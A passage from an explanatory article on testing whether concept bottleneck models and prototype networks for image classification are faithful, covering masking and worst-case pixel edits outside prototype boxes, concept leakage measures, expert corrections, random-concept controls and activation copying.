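| COCO | Standard | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The paper recommends the newer designs, partly because they have lower adversarial values. But the masking results favor the standard model. Masking the right shape changed its scores almost ten times as much as masking the wrong one, while the newer models' scores changed by nearly the same amount in both cases.

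On the birds, covering the right body part had almost the same effect as covering the wrong one. Both figures are low partly because a typical bird lacks most of the listed attributes. If a concept is present in a quarter of the photographs and a predictor outputs "absent" whenever the relevant part is hidden, covering that part gives a figure of only 0.25. Comparing the two figures is therefore more informative than looking at their size. Patches in the average colour of the training images gave a similar pattern to black ones, which suggests that the result is not just due to black patches disturbing the network wherever they fall.

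### Hidden tails and redundant cues

In one example from Raman and colleagues, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. They conclude that the model predicts the colour from the head or body. Covering only the tail cannot quite prove this, because the model might use the tail when it is visible and the chest when it is not. The table shows the yellow-tail scores of three invented predictors for a bird with a yellow tail and chest.

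| What the predictor uses | Tail covered | Chest covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chest only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Covering the chest alone separates the last two predictors, but covering the tail alone does not. Covering both at once shows whether a third part, such as the head, can also supply the colour. If many parts could replace one another, a researcher may have to try every combination, and ten parts give 1,024. A better edit would be to put a grey tail on the bird with the yellow chest and see which part the score follows.

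Raman and colleagues also give a theorem on how well a network can predict one concept from others. Take s cues of the kind "a yellow chest means a yellow tail". Each is right at least 1 − α of the time and applies to at least a share β of the birds. A predictor that follows the first cue that applies then has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten cues that are right 98% of the time and each apply to 30% of birds, this is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.048. The predictor would get the tail right for about 95% of birds without looking at it. However, the proof multiplies the probabilities as if the cues were independent, and bird attributes are not. If all ten cues applied to the same 30% of birds, they would not help with the other 70%. The worry remains, though, because one cue that always works is enough, and when labels are assigned by species, the species is such a cue.

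Raman and colleagues consider it a defect when a model predicts tail colour accurately from the head. They argue that the score no longer reflects the presence of the concept, so it cannot explain the prediction, and that changes outside the tail can make it wrong. But they also acknowledge that some photographs hide the tail, and the chest may then be the only evidence. A birdwatcher who recognised the species would infer the tail colour in the same way and usually be right. The paper's definition of a concept's region, a minimal set of features that completely predicts the concept, even seems to allow such predictions. When every bird of a species has the same labels, the head can meet that definition for tail colour.

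The score is useful as an estimate of the tail's colour, at least for birds like those in training, but misleading as a reason for naming the species. The network has recognised the species from the head and filled in the usual tail colour. The final layer then counts the tail as evidence for the species, so the user sees two pieces of evidence that both come from the head.

### Changing pixels outside a prototype's box

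In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) applied a worst-case search to prototype networks. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its heatmap. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower the similarity as much as possible. If the box contained everything the similarity depended on, these changes would not lower it.

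| Model | Shift of the box | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. ProtoPool and TesNet are variants of ProtoPNet. For ProtoTree, the similarity fell little but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, presumably because the altered pixels also affected other prototypes. A box can therefore be roughly accurate for one match and still leave out much of what determines the predicted species.

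As with the shapes, this shows that outside pixels can change the match, but not that they contributed to it in the original photograph. The deletion tests on ProtoPNet's heatmaps are better evidence of whether pixels contributed, and they also revealed important pixels that the heatmaps had missed. When Sacha and colleagues used VGG16 as the underlying network, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0%, which they attribute to VGG16's narrower receptive field.

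They also partly remedied the problem by covering random rectangles in the training images and penalising ProtoPNet if its similarity map changed when they hid everything outside the highlighted region. The fall in similarity then shrank to 1.7%, and accuracy on the altered images rose to 74.0%. Training on hidden regions resembles the test but isn't identical to it, so the improvement is better evidence than the improved Grad-CAM maps of the concept model trained on the Grad-CAM formula. The random rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary photographs.

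### What happens when someone corrects a concept?

Concept bottleneck models let an expert overwrite a wrong concept score. If the model gives 0.9 for yellow wing and the wing is black, the expert enters 0 and the final layer recalculates the species. With a linear final layer, the size of the change can be calculated from the weights, so observing it adds no new information. A more useful test is whether predictions become more accurate when the expert enters the true concept values. Accuracy may not improve if the final layer relies on leakage, which is extra information encoded in the concept scores, because correcting the scores removes it. For example, a jointly trained model might use scores of 1.9 and 2.1 to separate mild from severe arthritis in two knees whose true concept value is 2. After correction, the final layer would receive 2 for both knees and lose that distinction.

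Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise the digits 4 and 5 on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's scores for 4 and 5. The true concept labels were always "absent", so they could not help with this task, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores of 0.02 and 0.10 both mean "not a 4", but the exact score also reflects how much a digit resembles a 4, which helps to identify it.

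In another experiment, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the bottleneck included only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not keep that information out of the other two scores.

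A model can have this problem even when its accuracy is high. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) showed this with pairs of models. On one set of artificial images, both models had a rounded accuracy of 100% on the concepts and on the label. After the researchers corrected every concept, one model matched a final layer trained on true concepts, while the other, which had much weaker concept supervision, fell 67.4 percentage points short. Its concept scores had been on the right side of the threshold, but its final layer depended on their exact values.

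Parisini and colleagues regard poor results after correction as proof of leakage, but good results do not rule it out. Concept embedding models meet such corrections during training, for example, and can respond better to them while leaking more. They therefore measure leakage directly:

concepts-task leakage = max(0, information the score gives about the label − information the true concept gives) / total information in the label

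If the true concept supplies 30% of the information needed to determine the label and the score supplies 50%, the leakage is 0.2. Across eight datasets, this measure's correlation with the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. This is only moderate support, since the shortfall is an imperfect sign of leakage. The measure was also close to zero for independently trained models that pass on only "present" or "absent", which is more reassuring because Parisini and colleagues expect no leakage there by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure that such models don't leak, because many yes-or-no scores can together reveal a lot about an image. A measure that averages over single concepts could miss this.

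Two other groups proposed measures in the same month. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, validated their measure in controlled experiments on synthetic data, a calibration that most attribution checks lack. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well learned and true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to it. A concept such as "young" should not help to recognise men, so if the model's score for "young" does help, that score must contain other information.

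Correcting only a few concepts can make predictions worse for a different reason. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird models on sets of 50 attributes, with an unlabelled channel for information the attributes leave out. They then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. For models trained to do well after complete correction, the average loss ended slightly below its starting value, but in 91.2% of the orders it rose above that value along the way. A penalty on harmful steps cut this share to 51.4%. The rises were small, with an average peak of 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it.

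Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting only some concepts can create a combination that was absent from the final layer's training data. If a model mistakes a crow for a yellow bird and an expert corrects only the wing, the final layer receives a black wing and a yellow belly. The layer may then predict poorly even if no score contains leakage. Poor results are therefore stronger evidence of leakage when the expert corrects every concept.

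*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so some leakage is necessary for accuracy, and that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. This is a reasonable defence of a useful model, but leakage weakens the built-in explanation, which lists only the named concepts. Verghese and colleagues also prove that corrections can do any amount of damage even when one of two proposed conditions for harmless leakage holds exactly and the other almost exactly.

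Reducing leakage does not fix locality either. Raman and colleagues tried a remedy that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, a connection that lets extra information bypass the concepts, but deeper predictors still had adversarial values close to 1.

### Random concepts as a control

Researchers can also replace a model's concepts with meaningless ones and see whether the model gets worse. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using models that add a concept layer to a trained network. Each concept score is normally a learned weighted sum of the network's activations, but they used random weights and trained only the final layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of random concepts grew. Models with meaningful concepts did only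 marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

Suppose, for example, that the activations vary in only two ways, a and b. Call the random mixture 2a + b "yellow wing" and the mixture a − b "black cap". If the scores are 7 and 2, then a must be 3 and b must be 1. The final layer can undo the mixing and classify the image from a and b, so the names of the concepts don't affect the classification. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this works exactly if the activations lie in a linear space with no more dimensions than there are concepts and the original classifier is linear in those activations.

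They then tested trained concepts on artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, where the true concepts are known. They compared the learned final layer with a fixed rule that always gives the right class from the true concepts. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the fixed rule should work too.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned final layer | Accuracy, fixed rule |
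|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, which matches images with text | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

None of the failures were visible with the learned final layer. With labels from Grounding DINO, the concepts were 85% accurate, but the fixed rule did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. The detector often missed concepts that were present, and a model that mostly predicts "absent" can still be right most of the time. Random label errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but the model learned consistent errors as part of the concept.

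The fixed rule checks the meaning of the scores without an attribution map, but it needs a task where someone knows the correct rule. It also doesn't test locality, because a yellow-tail score the network inferred from the head would pass as long as it was accurate. It doesn't rule out leakage either. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the learned final layer used leaked information even when the concepts were perfectly accurate.

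### Changing activations inside the network

Copying activations from the network's run on one picture into its run on another can show how the concept predictor gets from a photograph to a concept score, which editing either one does not show. The tests on transformers with known circuits used this method. Suppose software draws the same bird twice, once with a yellow tail and once with a grey one. Copying activations from the yellow-tail run into the grey-tail run, one location at a time, shows which locations raise the yellow-tail score. The pictures differ only in the tail, so any effect must start there.

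An intervention can locate an effect without showing what the activations there represent. In a deep layer, the activations over the head may already contain information about the tail, the same problem that affects ProtoPNet's heatmaps. The result also depends on what replaces the original activations, as it did in the models with known circuits. If the bird's chest is yellow in both pictures, a predictor that accepts either the chest or the tail as a cue gives both pictures the same score, so copying activations between them cannot show that it also uses the tail.

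### Finding the right thing to change

All these experiments require someone to know what to edit. In the stop-sign experiments, researchers knew to remove the yellow square because they had put it there. The bird dataset marks the centre of each body part but not its outline, so Raman and colleagues had to approximate the regions with circles. Some concepts depend on the whole picture, so nothing lies outside their region and every predictor passes the locality test automatically.

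Attribution maps can help at this stage even if they aren't trustworthy. If a map for tail colour highlights the head, a researcher can edit the head and measure whether the score changes. A false alarm wastes only one experiment. A miss is more serious because nobody will test the region the map left out, and Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments with hidden tags and stripes suggest that this is a real risk. Interventions can therefore replace attribution maps as evidence about a cue, but only once someone suspects that cue.
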